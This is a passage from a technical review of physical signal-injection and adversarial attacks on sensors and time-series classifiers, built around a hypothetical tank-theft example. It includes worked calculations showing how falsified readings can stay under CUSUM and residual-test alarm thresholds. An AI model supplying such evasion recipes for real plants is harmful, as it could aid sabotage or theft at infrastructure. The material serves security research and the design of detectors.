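Making a thermometer show 80 degrees when the true temperature is 70 is harder than just making it wrong, because the attacker has to get the signal's amplitude right. Suppose the water thief uses rectification to raise the tank's level reading. To hide the leak for a minute, the thief has to make the false offset grow to 18 millimetres. The offset is proportional to the square of the signal strength, so if the signal arrives 10% stronger than the thief calculated, the offset grows to 21.8 millimetres and the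 reported rise is 33.8 millimetres instead of 30.

According to Jiang, Long and colleagues, few attacks achieve absolute timing, and little work shows precise control of voltages without physical access to the target. In almost all the controlling attacks they reviewed, the attacker could watch the sensor's output while adjusting the signal. T also changes with small movements, so these attacks often work only on stationary targets in a known position. This matters less at the tank, where the sensors are bolted in place.

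### Distance, cost and equipment

Xiao and colleagues point out that researchers tend to choose assumptions that help their attacks succeed. They therefore rated how practical published attacks were. The ratings cover the attacker's prior knowledge of the sensor, the longest distance demonstrated, and the cost and size of the equipment.

| Attack | Prior knowledge of the sensor | Distance shown | Equipment |
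|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound on microphones | None specific to the model | Up to about 20 m | Mostly cheap and portable, but harder to carry for long-range attacks |
| Sound on motion sensors | Resonant frequency | Up to 7.7 m | Usually needs an audio amplifier, which limits portability |
| Laser that overwhelms a light sensor | None specific to the model | More than 10 m | Under $100 and hand-held in some studies, but often needs a fixed mount at long range |
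| Radio waves through the air | Frequencies to which the wiring responds | Often 10 cm or less | Often bulky and more than $10,000 |
| Electrical interference through cables | Frequencies to which the circuit responds | More than 10 m in some studies | From under $1,000 to more than $10,000 |

The best figures don't always come from the same experiment. For example, an attacker may have to choose between an ultrasound device that works across a large room and one that fits in a bag. Jiang, Long and colleagues also warn that distances from different electromagnetic studies can barely be compared, because researchers use different equipment and set-ups. They want future studies to report success rates over repeated trials and details such as the target's casing and orientation.

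The knowledge rating covers only what the attacker must know about the sensor. Ultrasound attacks score well because nearly all microphones distort high-frequency sound in a similar way, so the attacker doesn't need to know which microphone the device uses. An attacker who wants to fool the classifier that processes the microphone's output may still need to know the classifier's internals or have a way to test signals against it.

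The ratings suggest that the tank would be difficult to attack from outside the building. Its level sensor measures pressure, and researchers have falsified pressure readings with a laser, but Xiao and colleagues give that attack the lowest scores for cost and size because the equipment cost more than $10,000 and needed a fixed installation. A thief using radio waves might have to place an antenna close to the sensor's wiring, where they might also be able to cut into the cable.

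### How closely an attacker can shape the readings

Acoustic attacks on accelerometers provide some of the best evidence that an attacker can shape a sensor's output. In 2017, a University of Michigan team tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. IEEE Spectrum's *Smartphone Accelerometers Can Be Fooled by Sound Waves* reported that the team could briefly alter the output of 75% of the models and control the output of 65% indefinitely. In one demonstration, they made a graph of the readings spell "WALNUT". EEJournal noted that sensors with less accurate converters produced a messier trace.

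An attacker can therefore use sound to draw a recognisable curve in a sensor's output, at least under favourable conditions. The team worked with exposed sensors on a circuit board and could record their output. An attacker gets less information from a sensor inside a phone or drone. A word also stays legible when its letters are slightly too tall or too late, whereas the fast gradient sign method may require one reading to go up and the next to go down, a pattern that timing errors would scramble.

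*PowerRadio* (Jiang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) describes similar limits for an attack through a building's electrical earth wiring. The researchers affected 17 sensors by adding a constant offset, a repeating wave or short pulses. They put stripes across a security camera's picture and injected false pulses into a speed sensor and voice commands into conference microphones. They say producing a precise output is a significant challenge because the attacker has limited control over how the signal changes inside the sensor.

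There is therefore strong evidence that attackers can push readings up or down, add a wave or create noise from a distance, but only weak evidence that they can set each reading. Microphones may be an exception, because they take readings quickly and can turn a carefully shaped ultrasound signal back into ordinary sound. *A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* (2024) describes VRIFLE, an attack that uses this effect on speech recognition. While a person is speaking, VRIFLE uses ultrasound to add an adversarial perturbation that people nearby can't hear, which makes the software misrecognise the speech in real time.

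An attacker does not always need such fine control. The water thief could leave the level sensor alone and raise the outlet-flow reading by a constant 0.3 litres a second. The reported outflow would then be 1.8 litres a second against an inflow of 2.0, a difference consistent with the true rise in level of 12 millimetres a minute. The thief would not have to time the signal to particular readings. If the signal arrived 10% too strong and rectification made the offset 21% too large, the reported flows and level would disagree by 3.8 millimetres a minute, compared with 18 for the undisguised leak. A classifier that tolerates ordinary measurement error might miss the smaller discrepancy. Like a fully falsified level reading, this attack does not depend on a flaw in the classifier.

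An attacker who does want to exploit a flaw in the model can search only among signals the equipment can produce. The attacker looks for a combination of signal properties, such as frequency and strength, that changes the label, rather than computing the ideal change to every reading and then trying to reproduce it. Xiao and colleagues report that researchers have done this with gradient descent, and with trial-based search methods when they could not see inside the model. The attacker still needs a copy of the system or some way to observe its outputs.

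*A Survey of Wireless Sensing Security from a Role-Based View* includes an attack that uses sound against cameras. Many cameras use motion sensors to compensate for shaking hands. Sound can make a camera correct for movement that never happened, which blurs the picture and can mislead software that recognises objects in it. The attacker can choose among different kinds of blur, but not the value of each pixel.

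Activity recognition is closer to the tank's problem, because the classifier reads a window of motion data and labels it as an activity such as sitting, walking or running. In tests on stored data, small changes to accelerometer readings almost always changed the label. Changes made with sound are cruder. The Michigan team used a $5 speaker to add a false rhythm to a fitness tracker's readings, and the tracker counted steps that nobody had taken. A 3 Hz wave might also make a classifier label a seated person as running. But a wave strong enough to imitate running would change the readings by a large and obvious amount, unlike the small changes in the tests on stored data.

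Some systems recognise activities from the way people's bodies disturb WiFi signals, without using motion sensors. In Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation*, the attacker alters WiFi packets to mislead a deep-learning model that does this. The perturbation arrives through the same radio channel the system uses for sensing, so the attacker does not have to find a resonance or a badly shielded wire. Success against WiFi sensing is therefore little evidence of whether sound could do the same to an accelerometer.

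### Feedback control and sensor fusion

A false reading may have little effect on a machine that keeps correcting itself. Xiao and colleagues cite drone flight controllers that are immune to most injected waves above about 5 Hz. A feedback controller also makes readings more predictable, since each one should follow from the machine's previous actions. Software can compare the expected reading with the actual one and raise an alarm or switch to a safe mode if they differ too much.

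But feedback can also amplify an attack. A camera stabiliser given false motion data will move the camera to correct an error that does not exist. The risk is greater when the sensor measures a rate of change. If a gyroscope reads one degree per second too high and nothing else corrects it, the estimated heading will be off by 60 degrees after a minute. A small, constant offset can therefore do more harm than a large, rapid oscillation.

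Sensor fusion combines measurements from several sensors, so the result is harder to falsify. Different models of motion sensor usually have different resonant frequencies, so one tone is unlikely to affect them all. Two converters on the same sensor can also help if they sample at different rates. The 2,003 Hz tone appears at 3 Hz when sampled 100 times a second, but at 23 Hz when sampled 90 times a second. A real 3 Hz movement would appear at 3 Hz at both rates.

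Fusion works less well when the software relies mostly on one sensor. Some self-driving systems combine satellite navigation with motion sensors and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Xiao and colleagues describe a study in which the satellite signal dominated whenever the other two were uncertain, so an attacker who falsified it at those moments could take over the position estimate. Extra sensors also offer little protection against interference that reaches all of them through a shared power cable. Xiao and colleagues conclude that feedback control, fusion and learned models make many of these attacks harder, but that none can prevent them completely.

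### Shielding, line of sight and laboratory conditions

Some doubted from the start that the accelerometer attacks mattered outside the laboratory. In Dark Reading's *Sound Waves Used to Hack Common Data Sensors*, Mike Murray of the mobile security company Lookout called the Michigan work "academic in nature" and saw no real-world risk, because few systems used accelerometer data for anything dangerous. Trippel, a member of the Michigan team, agreed that an attacker would have to be nearby and know something about how the software processed the readings. His teammate Kevin Fu called the work a proof of concept and hoped it would make manufacturers ask why they trust their sensors.

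Later work answers part of Murray's objection by demonstrating an effect on finished consumer products. *Siren Song* (2025) shows that sound can interfere with how virtual- and augmented-reality headsets track their position and orientation, which disturbs what the wearer sees. It does not show that anyone could use sound to make a classifier in an industrial plant produce a chosen label.

Shielding is the most obvious defence against radio waves. Jiang, Long and colleagues rate its robustness as low because an attacker can transmit 10,000 times more power to overcome a shield that weakens the signal by 40 decibels. This is true in principle, but an attack that needs 10 watts against an unshielded sensor would then need 100 kilowatts, and the equipment for that would be too large to carry in a backpack. Good shielding would therefore stop many attackers, provided that it also covers the cables.

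Manufacturers already test most electronic devices for electromagnetic interference, but these tests cover limited frequency ranges and were not designed for an attacker who searches for the weakest point. Filters can also fall short because even a short piece of wire after the filter can pick up a signal. Optical fibre replaces the electrical cable that lets the interference in, but rewiring an existing plant is expensive.

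Lasers need a clear path to the sensor, and walls weaken sound and radio waves. *PowerRadio* instead sends the signal through earth wiring, which often connects sockets in different rooms. Jiang, Ji and colleagues interfered with cameras and microphones up to 15 metres away, without line of sight. In their example, a burglar uses an outdoor socket to put stripes across an indoor camera's picture, so the detection software does not recognise an intruder. The burglar has to know which camera is inside and find a socket on connected wiring. At the tank, a thief would need a socket whose earth wire connects to the level or flow sensor.

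The objection about laboratory conditions is harder to answer, because most electromagnetic experiments still place the attacker close to the target or touching it. Researchers often assume that a stronger amplifier or better antenna would extend the range, but Jiang, Long and colleagues found that few have tested this. Greater power also makes the equipment larger and more expensive, and loud ultrasound can produce audible noise that reveals the attacker. Many researchers also propose a defence at the end of a paper without building or testing it.

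### Sensors altered before installation

An attacker who can tamper with a sensor before a plant installs it does not need to rely on accidental weaknesses. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a hardware trojan, a hidden change to the sensor's analogue circuit that stays inactive until it receives a particular physical signal. A dishonest designer, factory or repair firm could add it. Some versions contain extra parts that recognise the trigger, while others change existing parts to make the sensor more sensitive to an outside signal.

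Wang and colleagues tested trojans in 14 sensors based on six physical principles. On average, the trigger worked more than 95% of the time, and the altered sensors differed from normal ones by less than 5% in drift, background noise and response time. Ordinary acceptance tests might therefore miss the change. Once triggered, a trojan can disable the sensor, fix its output at a preset value or let the attacker vary the readings over time.

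A trojan can keep the output at the preset value after the trigger signal stops, which ordinary signal injection usually cannot do. In the tank, a trojan could hold the outlet meter at 1.8 litres a second while the thief drew water. The false reading would remain consistent as long as the real flows stayed constant, but not if an operator changed the pump speed. Varying the output could solve this, but the attacker would need to know the new flow. The 95% figure measures how often the trojans responded to their triggers, not how accurately an attacker could reproduce a computed waveform.

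## Whether the altered readings could come from the real system

False readings are admissible if the real sensors could have produced them and they still mislead the classifier after the system's real preprocessing. An attacker who aims sound or radio waves at a sensor automatically meets part of this condition, because the false values come out of the real transducer and converter. A researcher who edits stored sensor data has to enforce the whole condition deliberately, and standard attack software does not do this by default.

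| What the readings must fit | What this means at the tank |
|---|---|
| Preprocessing | If the converter works in steps of 1 mm, a level of 812.37 mm cannot occur |
| The other channels | The level has to rise by the inflow minus the outflow |
| The speed of the physical quantity | Even with the outlet shut, the inflow raises the level by only 2 mm a second |
| Time | A reading keeps its value in all 60 windows that contain it, and the attacker chooses it before seeing the next one |

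### Changes that normalisation rules out

Many classifiers, including the one at CERN, normalise each window of readings by subtracting the window's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For example, a window with readings of 10, 12, 14 and 16 has a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of about 2.236, so the network receives −1.342, −0.447, 0.447 and 1.342. After normalisation, any window whose readings are not all equal has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

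Suppose an attack adds 0.1 to the last normalised value, which becomes 1.442. The mean is then 0.025 instead of 0, and the standard deviation is 1.034 instead of 1. No four raw readings normalise to this result, so an attacker could not produce it by falsifying the sensor's readings and would have to write to the computer's memory after the normalisation step.

The attacker might try to convert the change back into raw units. An increase of 0.1 in the normalized value corresponds to 0.224 in raw units, so the last reading becomes 16.224. But the software recalculates the mean and standard deviation from the altered window, and the network receives −1.322, −0.457, 0.408 and 1.370. The last value has moved by 0.029 instead of 0.1, and the third, which the attacker did not change, has moved by 0.039. A perturbation that fools the network in the laboratory may therefore fail in the real software.

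In their April 2026 study of the network that helps align crystals at CERN, Fink and colleagues prove that some altered versions of a normalised window could not have come from any raw window. This holds for every window that is not constant, however small the permitted change. Padding creates a similar problem, because an attack on the stored array can alter the added zeros, which no sensor reading can change.

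The researchers measured the effect on 296 test windows, on which the network's accuracy was 0.939 before any attack. When they ran a naive attack directly on the normalised values, the attack software reported a robust accuracy of 0.095, with only 28 windows still classified correctly. After they passed each altered window through the deployed preprocessing and checked it against the noise limits, robust accuracy rose to 0.767, or 227 windows. An attack that respected all the constraints from the start left robust accuracy at 0.794, or 235 windows.

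| Constraint left out of the search | Attack library | Robust accuracy reported by the software | Robust accuracy after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Foolbox | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Noise that the two channels share | Foolbox | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| Shared noise, normalisation and padding | Foolbox | 0.095 | 0.767 |
| None | ART | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Recalculation of the mean and standard deviation | ART | 0.777 | 0.868 |
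| Padding that stays at zero | ART | 0.716 | 0.919 |

After the check, the naive attack still did slightly better than the correct one, probably because the check let through some windows that the full noise model would exclude. The check covered the padding and the size of the change in each channel, but apparently not the rule that the channels share most of their noise.

The two libraries also give different robust accuracies under the same constraints, 0.794 and 0.838. Both search for a damaging change and can miss one, so the true robust accuracy may be lower than both.

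To run the correct attack, Fink and colleagues placed an extra layer in front of the network. This layer applies the noise limits, normalisation and padding, so ordinary attack software searches only among permitted changes. They point out that per-window normalisation is standard in time-series classification, so other published results may be distorted in the same way. The size of that distortion is unclear because the gap of 70 percentage points comes from a single network. The tank's classifier would avoid this distortion because it rescales by fixed constants.

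### Agreement between channels

The two monitors at CERN respond to the same beam, so a fluctuation in the beam moves both. Fink and colleagues write the disturbance to channel c at time t as

δ(t, c) = σ(c) · [0.10 · u(t) + 0.02 · v(t, c)],

where σ(c) is the channel's standard deviation in that window, and u and v lie between −1 and 1. Both channels have the same u, which represents the beam. Each has its own v, which represents electronic noise. Measured in standard deviations, the disturbances to the two channels can never differ by more than 0.04. If each channel could instead move freely by up to 0.12, they could differ by 0.24. That extra freedom accounts for the drop from 0.794 to 0.669 in the table.

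This formula describes noise rather than an intruder's changes. An intruder who could write to one monitor's readings would not have to disturb the other monitor's readings too, or stay within such narrow limits.

Further training on altered windows, called adversarial fine-tuning, helped most against large disturbances. It raised robust accuracy from 0.392 to 0.578 when the noise limits were doubled, and from 0.872 to 0.919 when they were halved. Accuracy on clean data rose slightly, from 0.939 to 0.943, perhaps because the altered windows added variety to a small training set.

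At the tank, the channels obey a stricter rule. With the level h in millimetres and the flows q in litres a second, each second should bring

h(t + 1) − h(t) = q_in(t) − q_out(t),

apart from measurement error. Some detectors test relations like this one directly. Even without such a detector, a false level that breaks the rule gives the classifier a window unlike any that a sound tank would produce.

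An attacker may need only a rough estimate of a relation between channels to preserve it in altered readings. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) studied recordings from an open research platform for surgical robots with cable-driven arms. As a cable stretches, one joint's reported position drifts from its true position, and the difference between the reported positions of two other motors changes roughly in proportion to that drift. Falsifying only the joint's position breaks this relation. The researchers found that an attacker who altered both quantities could defeat a test of the relation if the attacker's estimate of the ratio was accurate to within 10%. The ratio varied by 6% between a loaded and an unloaded arm, and an attacker could estimate it from a public dataset.

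### How fast a reading can change

An attacker who alters the reported position of one of the robot's joints can make it jump from one reading to the next, but an attacker who alters the command sent to the arm has to wait for the arm to move. Zhang and colleagues fitted a model of each joint's movement to the robot's logs and found that, after a sudden change in the command, the joints took between 9 and 26 milliseconds to cover 90% of the distance. The robot logs 660 readings a second, so a commanded jump appears in the data as a ramp 6 to 17 readings long.

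The tank works the same way, only more slowly. An attacker can raise the real level by 2 millimetres a second by fully opening the inlet and closing the outlet. If they instead overwrite the level reading, they can raise it by half a metre at once, but no pipe in the building could deliver that much water so quickly, and even a simple limit on the rate of change would reject the reading.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how the shape of a false movement affects the chance of detecting it. They added a sudden step, a steady ramp or random noise to the reported joint positions, and a neural network examined the data in windows of 227 milliseconds. They measured the smallest change at which the network scored an altered window above a clean one 90% of the time. This corresponded to an error at the instrument's tip of 0.03 millimetres for noise, 0.14 for a step and 1.30 for a ramp. They treat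 1 millimetre as the largest clinically acceptable error, so a ramp could exceed that limit without reaching the 90% detection level.

These figures overstate how well a working alarm would perform. The monitor would judge 15,850 windows during an hour of surgery, so even a low rate of false alarms per window would interrupt the surgeon often. When the researchers limited the false alarms, the network could not reliably detect steps, ramps or noise of any size they tested. All the recordings also came from normal operation, not from attacks on a moving robot. The researchers added the false positions to the data afterwards and used their model to reconstruct how the arm would have responded to false commands.

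A limit on how fast readings can change favours patient attackers, because it rules out sudden perturbations but allows slow ones, such as the thief's false rise of half a millimetre a second. According to Zhang and colleagues, their network would miss any ramp slower than 0.77 degrees a second, however large the total error became, because each window would contain too little of it.

### Readings already sent and readings still to come

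Most attacks on stored data alter each window separately and ignore the overlap between windows, which can make the attacks look stronger than they are.

Suppose a classifier scores each window of three readings by adding them with weights of 1 for the oldest, −2 for the middle one and 3 for the newest. A higher score makes the label "normal" more likely, and the attacker can change each reading by at most 1. For a single stored window, the best attack raises the oldest and newest readings and lowers the middle one, which adds 6 to the score. When the next reading arrives, the newest reading becomes the middle one, where an increase lowers the score. An attacker who alternates between +1 and −1 therefore gains 6 in one window and loses 6 in the next. Raising every reading by 1 adds 2 to the score in every window. Over a long run, no sequence of changes can add more than 2 in every window,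 because the average gain cannot exceed 1 − 2 + 3 = 2.

An attack that looks strong on separate windows may therefore be only a third as strong when it has to keep an alarm silent. The ratio depends on the classifier, and an attack would lose much less strength against a model that gives similar weight to neighbouring readings.

Fink and colleagues use the term adversarial sequence for a run of neighbouring windows that all receive the wrong label, where any reading shared between windows has the same false value in each. They looked for one in a single recording by computing one disturbance for windows 190 to 205. The network should have reported that the crystal was aligned, but throughout the target region it reported a "partial well", a weaker effect that operators do not want. The scores changed smoothly from window to window, so an operator watching the curve would have seen no sudden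 jump.

The demonstration shows that noise of a realistic size could, in the worst case, mislead the network for longer than a moment. It does not show that anyone could do this live, because the search had the entire recording available and could use later readings to choose how to disturb earlier ones.

*INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) computes perturbations as data arrive. Its target is a network that forecasts household electricity use, so it predicts a number rather than a label. The attacker knows the network's internals but can see only a rolling buffer of recent readings. At each step, the attack calculates a range that should contain the next value. It alters the input only when this range is unusually wide compared with recent ones, which happens in fewer than 10% of steps.

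At the attacked steps, the forecast errors were up to 2.42 times as large as those caused by an earlier method that made a similar number of changes without choosing when to make them. This comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the method tends to select moments when the forecast would have been poor anyway. The range widens when demand is volatile, although the paper also describes a wide range as a sign of confidence. The published tables do not give the errors at the selected moments without an attack.

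Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues also tested a detector of altered inputs, measuring it by its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. With the smallest changes to one of the two datasets, the score was 0.369 against the earlier method and 0.165 against the new one. The detector caught many of the attacks but raised so many false alarms that its warnings were of little use.

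The study makes attacks more realistic by removing the attacker's access to the full history, but it does not specify that readings already delivered keep their values. The network's input is a window of recent readings, and the attack methods normally change all of it. If each attack rewrites the whole window again, the attacker needs access to the buffer in the computer's memory, not just control of the sensor.

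Computing the perturbation faster does not remove this obstacle either. *GENADA* trains a separate network to produce a perturbation in a single pass, avoiding the repeated calculations of gradient-based attacks. On three archive datasets, it changed 18.5% to 97.3% of the labels, depending on the dataset and target model. But the generator takes a complete series as its input, so the change to the first reading can depend on the last. By the time an attacker at the sensor has collected the whole series, the readings have already reached the classifier.

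An attacker could forecast the missing readings instead. This would be easy for the tank while the pumps run steadily, because the level a minute from now can be calculated from the current flows. It would be harder for a heartbeat or a hand gesture, where a small timing error would put the perturbation in the wrong place. An attacker who controls the archive doesn't need to forecast, because the whole series has already been recorded and can be edited.

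### Why small changes show in a plotted series

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually want changes that a person cannot see. Those who moved to time series kept this aim but found it much harder to achieve. *TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) changes one pixel of a photograph and one reading of a heart trace by the same proportion, 37.72%. The pixel is hard to find among its neighbours, but the reading stands out as a spike. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) likens changing one point of a series to changing a whole line of pixels.

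The fast gradient sign method makes the problem worse because it moves every reading up or down by the full ε. If it raises one reading and lowers the next, the step between them changes by 2ε. When this repeats along the series, it produces what *SWAP* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes as a sawtooth pattern with sharp peaks, though the same pattern would look like faint grain in a photograph.

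An early remedy, the smooth gradient method of 2022, tries to fool the classifier while keeping the changes to neighbouring readings similar. It penalises the sum of |r(t + 1) − r(t)|, where r(t) is the change to reading t. The result looks smoother, but Dong and colleagues note that the attack succeeds less often.

In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) replace this fixed penalty with a second neural network, the discriminator, which learns to tell altered series from clean ones. They train it on strong attacks first, then weaken the attacks by 20% at a time so that it learns to recognise subtler changes. They design the final attack to fool both the classifier and the discriminator at once. They score the attack's efficiency as 1 minus the classifier's F1 score, and its concealability as 1 minus the discriminator's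 F1 score.

| Method | Efficiency | Concealability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repeated gradient attack | 0.861 | 0.239 |
| Smooth gradient method | 0.618 | 0.641 |
| Discriminator, losses added together | 0.744 | 0.878 |
| Discriminator, losses combined as a harmonic mean | 0.819 | 0.800 |

On average, across six datasets and four kinds of classifier, the method concealed attacks much better with a modest loss of efficiency. However, the discriminator that measures concealment also guides the attack. A defender could train a new discriminator on the concealed attacks and might catch more of them. The method also worked poorly with an attack that uses only the classifier's outputs, which is closer to what an outsider could attempt.

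SFAttack, a method by Gu, Zhong and colleagues, concentrates the perturbation on the stretch of the series that best distinguishes one class from another, and makes it about a tenth as strong elsewhere. It also filters slow components out of the perturbation, because the researchers believe that people notice a shift in level more readily than a rapid ripple. On heart traces, gestures and speech sounds, the attack succeeded 83.7% of the time on average, and its perturbations were about 17.4% smaller overall than those of competing methods.

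*SFAttack* favors rapid ripples, which contradicts the idea behind smoothing. The study measured visibility by calculated distances and by the amount of slow change, which the method removes by design. Neither measure shows what a viewer would notice, so the study does not establish which kind of change is harder to see.

The better choice of alteration probably depends on the sensor. In the surgical-robot recordings, added noise was the easiest change to detect in the reported positions, because the motors filter out the surgeon's hand tremor. In the commands, which still contain the tremor, the network detected neither noise nor ramps at any size the researchers tried. A ripple can be hard to notice in a signal that already fluctuates, but would look out of place in the level readings from a large tank.

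Averaging readings in the controller would cancel a zigzag at the tank, and it would also weaken SFAttack's ripples. SFAttack keeps only waves faster than about one cycle in eight readings, and an average over ten readings would shrink these to less than a quarter of their size. The attacker would have to make them larger to compensate, which would defeat the purpose of hiding them.

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) also edits frequencies, but only within a selected stretch of time, and it allows slow changes. This lets the attack follow existing trends and cycles. However, a small edit to a few frequencies can produce a large spike when the software converts them back into readings, so the method has to rescale the perturbation for every window.

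Newer attack methods do not always produce more natural-looking readings. *GENADA*'s perturbations were smoother than those of a gradient attack in some cases and easier to see in others. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* (2026) still lists smoothness and the dependence of each reading on earlier ones as an open challenge for attack methods.

### Looking natural when nobody looks

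Visual tests make sense if a person examines the readings. A cardiologist may look at a heart trace before accepting a diagnosis, and the operators at CERN see both the monitor signals and the network's scores. But nobody inspects each of the 180 numbers that the tank's sensors produce every minute.

An operator watching a chart of the tank's level may miss even a crude attack. Suppose the chart shows levels from 0 to 2 metres and is 400 pixels high, so each pixel covers 5 millimetres. A zigzag that shifts the reading up and down by 2 millimetres would barely show, but a program that subtracts each reading from the next would find jumps of up to 4.5 millimetres where the water should rise by 0.5. A smooth false rise also looks natural on the chart, but if it does not match the flow meters, a single subtraction exposes it.

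*TSFool* is unusual because its evaluation includes both people and software. The attack is designed to keep an altered series close to typical examples of its true class. Its main measure, the camouflage coefficient, divides the altered series' distance from the centre of its true class by its distance from the centre of the wrong class, after adjusting for how widely each class is spread. A value below 1 means the altered series still resembles its true class more closely.

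Wang, Du and colleagues showed altered heart traces to 65 volunteers. For five of seven traces, most volunteers thought the altered trace fitted its true class better than the wrong one. In a second test, the volunteers compared *TSFool*'s traces with those from projected gradient descent, a standard attack, and preferred *TSFool*'s in all seven cases. But they were asked only which class a trace belonged to, and an investigator would want to know whether someone had tampered with it. For the two traces that looked more like the wrong class, it is debatable whether the classifier made a mistake.

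The researchers then ran four ordinary anomaly detectors on the altered series from ten datasets. The detectors' recall was between 8% and 32% for *TSFool* and between 49% and 71% for projected gradient descent. But recall was also low, between 7% and 34%, for an older attack that minimises the size of the change without matching the typical shape of a class. The perturbations from projected gradient descent were about five times as large as *TSFool*'s, while those from the older attack were only slightly larger than *TSFool*'s. The detectors may therefore have responded mostly to size, in which case *TSFool*'s more natural shape would have done little to help it evade them.

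## Whether existing monitoring would notice

A false reading that a real sensor could have produced may still contradict other evidence about the plant. A false tank level, for example, can disagree with the flow meters, earlier level readings or a gauge on the side of the tank. Whether the attack stays hidden depends on whether operators or automated checks look for such contradictions in time. Detection rates mean little without the matching false-alarm rates, because a more sensitive detector catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, and operators stop believing its alarms if too many are false.

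### What the checks compare

| Check | What it compares at the tank | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Range limit | The level with the height of the tank | Any level between empty and full |
| Rate limit | Each level with the one before | A false rise no faster than the inlet could cause |
| Residual test | The level with a model's prediction | Any error below the threshold |
| Cumulative sum (CUSUM) | A running total of residuals with a threshold | A steady error no larger than the allowance for noise |
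| Cross-sensor check | The change in level with inflow minus outflow | False readings that agree with each other |
| Learned detector | A window of readings with patterns from normal operation | Readings close enough to those patterns |
| Operator | The screen with experience, and sometimes with the tank itself | A plausible curve that nobody compares with a gauge |

A residual is the difference between a reading and the value a model predicted for it. *Variable Window and Deadline-Aware Sensor Attack Detector for Automotive CPS* (Akowuah, Fletcher and Kong) distinguishes stateless tests from stateful ones. A stateless test raises an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds a threshold, so a brief glitch can set it off. A stateful test, such as CUSUM, keeps a record of past residuals and responds to deviations that persist.

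*No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) groups the properties that detectors test into three kinds of consistency. Spatial consistency means that readings from different sensors agree with each other. For example, the change in a tank's water level should match the inflow minus the outflow. Temporal consistency means that each reading follows from earlier ones and from the commands sent to pumps and valves, including at the points where false readings begin and end. If an attacker replays a recording that starts at 900 millimetres when the true level is 1,200, the reported level drops by 300 millimetres in a second. Statistical consistency means that the readings keep their usual average, spread and noise. A real level sensor's readings fluctuate slightly even in still water, so a perfectly smooth line would fail a check on noise.

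### A cumulative sum on the tank

With the usual surplus of 0.5 litres a second, the level should rise by 5 millimetres every 10 seconds. Suppose the monitoring software predicts each level by adding 5 millimetres to the last reported one. The residual r is the prediction minus the new reading, and CUSUM uses it to update a running total S:

S(k) = max(0, S(k − 1) + r(k) − b)

The slack b allows for ordinary measurement error, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold. In this example the slack is 2 millimetres, the threshold is 14, and there is no noise.

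An attacker who wants the tank to overflow unnoticed could report a flat level or a rise of 3 millimetres per step instead of 5.

| Time | S with a flat level | Rise hidden by the flat level | S with a rise of 3 mm per step | Rise hidden by the slower rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 3 | 5 mm | 0 | 2 mm |
| 20 s | 6 | 10 mm | 0 | 4 mm |
| 30 s | 9 | 15 mm | 0 | 6 mm |
| 40 s | 12 | 20 mm | 0 | 8 mm |
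| 50 s | 15, alarm | 25 mm | 0 | 10 mm |
| 1 hour | | | 0 | 720 mm |

Reporting a flat level triggers the alarm at the fifth step. Under-reporting the level by a further 2 millimetres at each step never triggers it, because the slack exactly cancels each residual. After an hour, the reported level is 720 millimetres too low.

The test misses this because every prediction starts from the last reported level, which already contains the earlier errors. A check on the accumulated water balance would start from a verified level and add up all the water that had entered and left since. After an hour it would show a surplus of 1,800 litres, enough to raise the level by 1,800 millimetres, while the level sensor reported a rise of only 1,080 millimetres.

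If each flow meter could be wrong by 1%, the level calculated in the balance check could drift by up to 126 millimetres in an hour. A threshold of 150 millimetres would allow for that drift and still catch the attack after about 12.5 minutes. The operators would have to restart the calculation regularly from a trusted level, or the drift would eventually cause false alarms.

The slack also helps the water thief. Drawing 0.2 litres a second slows the rise by 2 millimetres per step, so a CUSUM for missing water would not raise an alarm, even without any falsified readings. At 0.3 litres a second, the CUSUM total would grow by 1 millimetre per step and pass the threshold after 150 seconds. The thief could prevent this by adding 1 millimetre to the reported rise every 10 seconds, a third of what it would take to hide the loss completely.

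### How much an attacker can hide at a given false-alarm rate

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks in Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to compare detectors against attackers who know the plant model, the test and the threshold, and who keep the test result just below that threshold. For each detector setting, it plots the average time between false alarms against the largest deviation such an attacker can cause per unit of time without raising an alarm.

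To apply the measure to the tank, suppose the noise in the residuals is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, and independent from one step to the next. The attacker overwrites the level reading and can therefore choose each residual.

| Test | Average time between false alarms | Most an attacker can hide in the first hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if one residual exceeds 3 mm either way | 62 minutes | 1,080 mm |
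| Alarm if one residual exceeds 4 mm either way | 44 hours | 1,440 mm |
| CUSUM in both directions, slack 0.5 mm, threshold 5 mm | 78 minutes | About 185 mm |

With a false alarm roughly every hour, CUSUM limits the attacker to about a sixth of what the stateless test allows. Urbina and colleagues also found that stateful tests did better on their measure. That many false alarms would still be too many for most control rooms, and the designer could reduce them only by loosening the limit on the attacker.

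The advantage of this measure over recall, the share of real attacks that a detector catches, is that it doesn't depend on which attacks the researchers included. Most recorded attacks were not designed to evade the detector under test, so a detector can catch every attack in a dataset and still let a patient attacker hide 720 millimetres of water an hour.

How much an attacker can hide without detection depends on how close the system is to danger. Akowuah and colleagues define a detection deadline, the estimated time at which the system could enter an unsafe state. Their detector for cars adds up residuals over a window and shortens the window as the deadline approaches, which gives a faster warning but more false alarms. At the tank, a similar test would become more sensitive as the water neared the brim. An attacker who had already under-reported the level for an hour could defeat this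 adjustment, because the software would calculate the deadline from the false level.

### Hiding an attack by changing a few sensors

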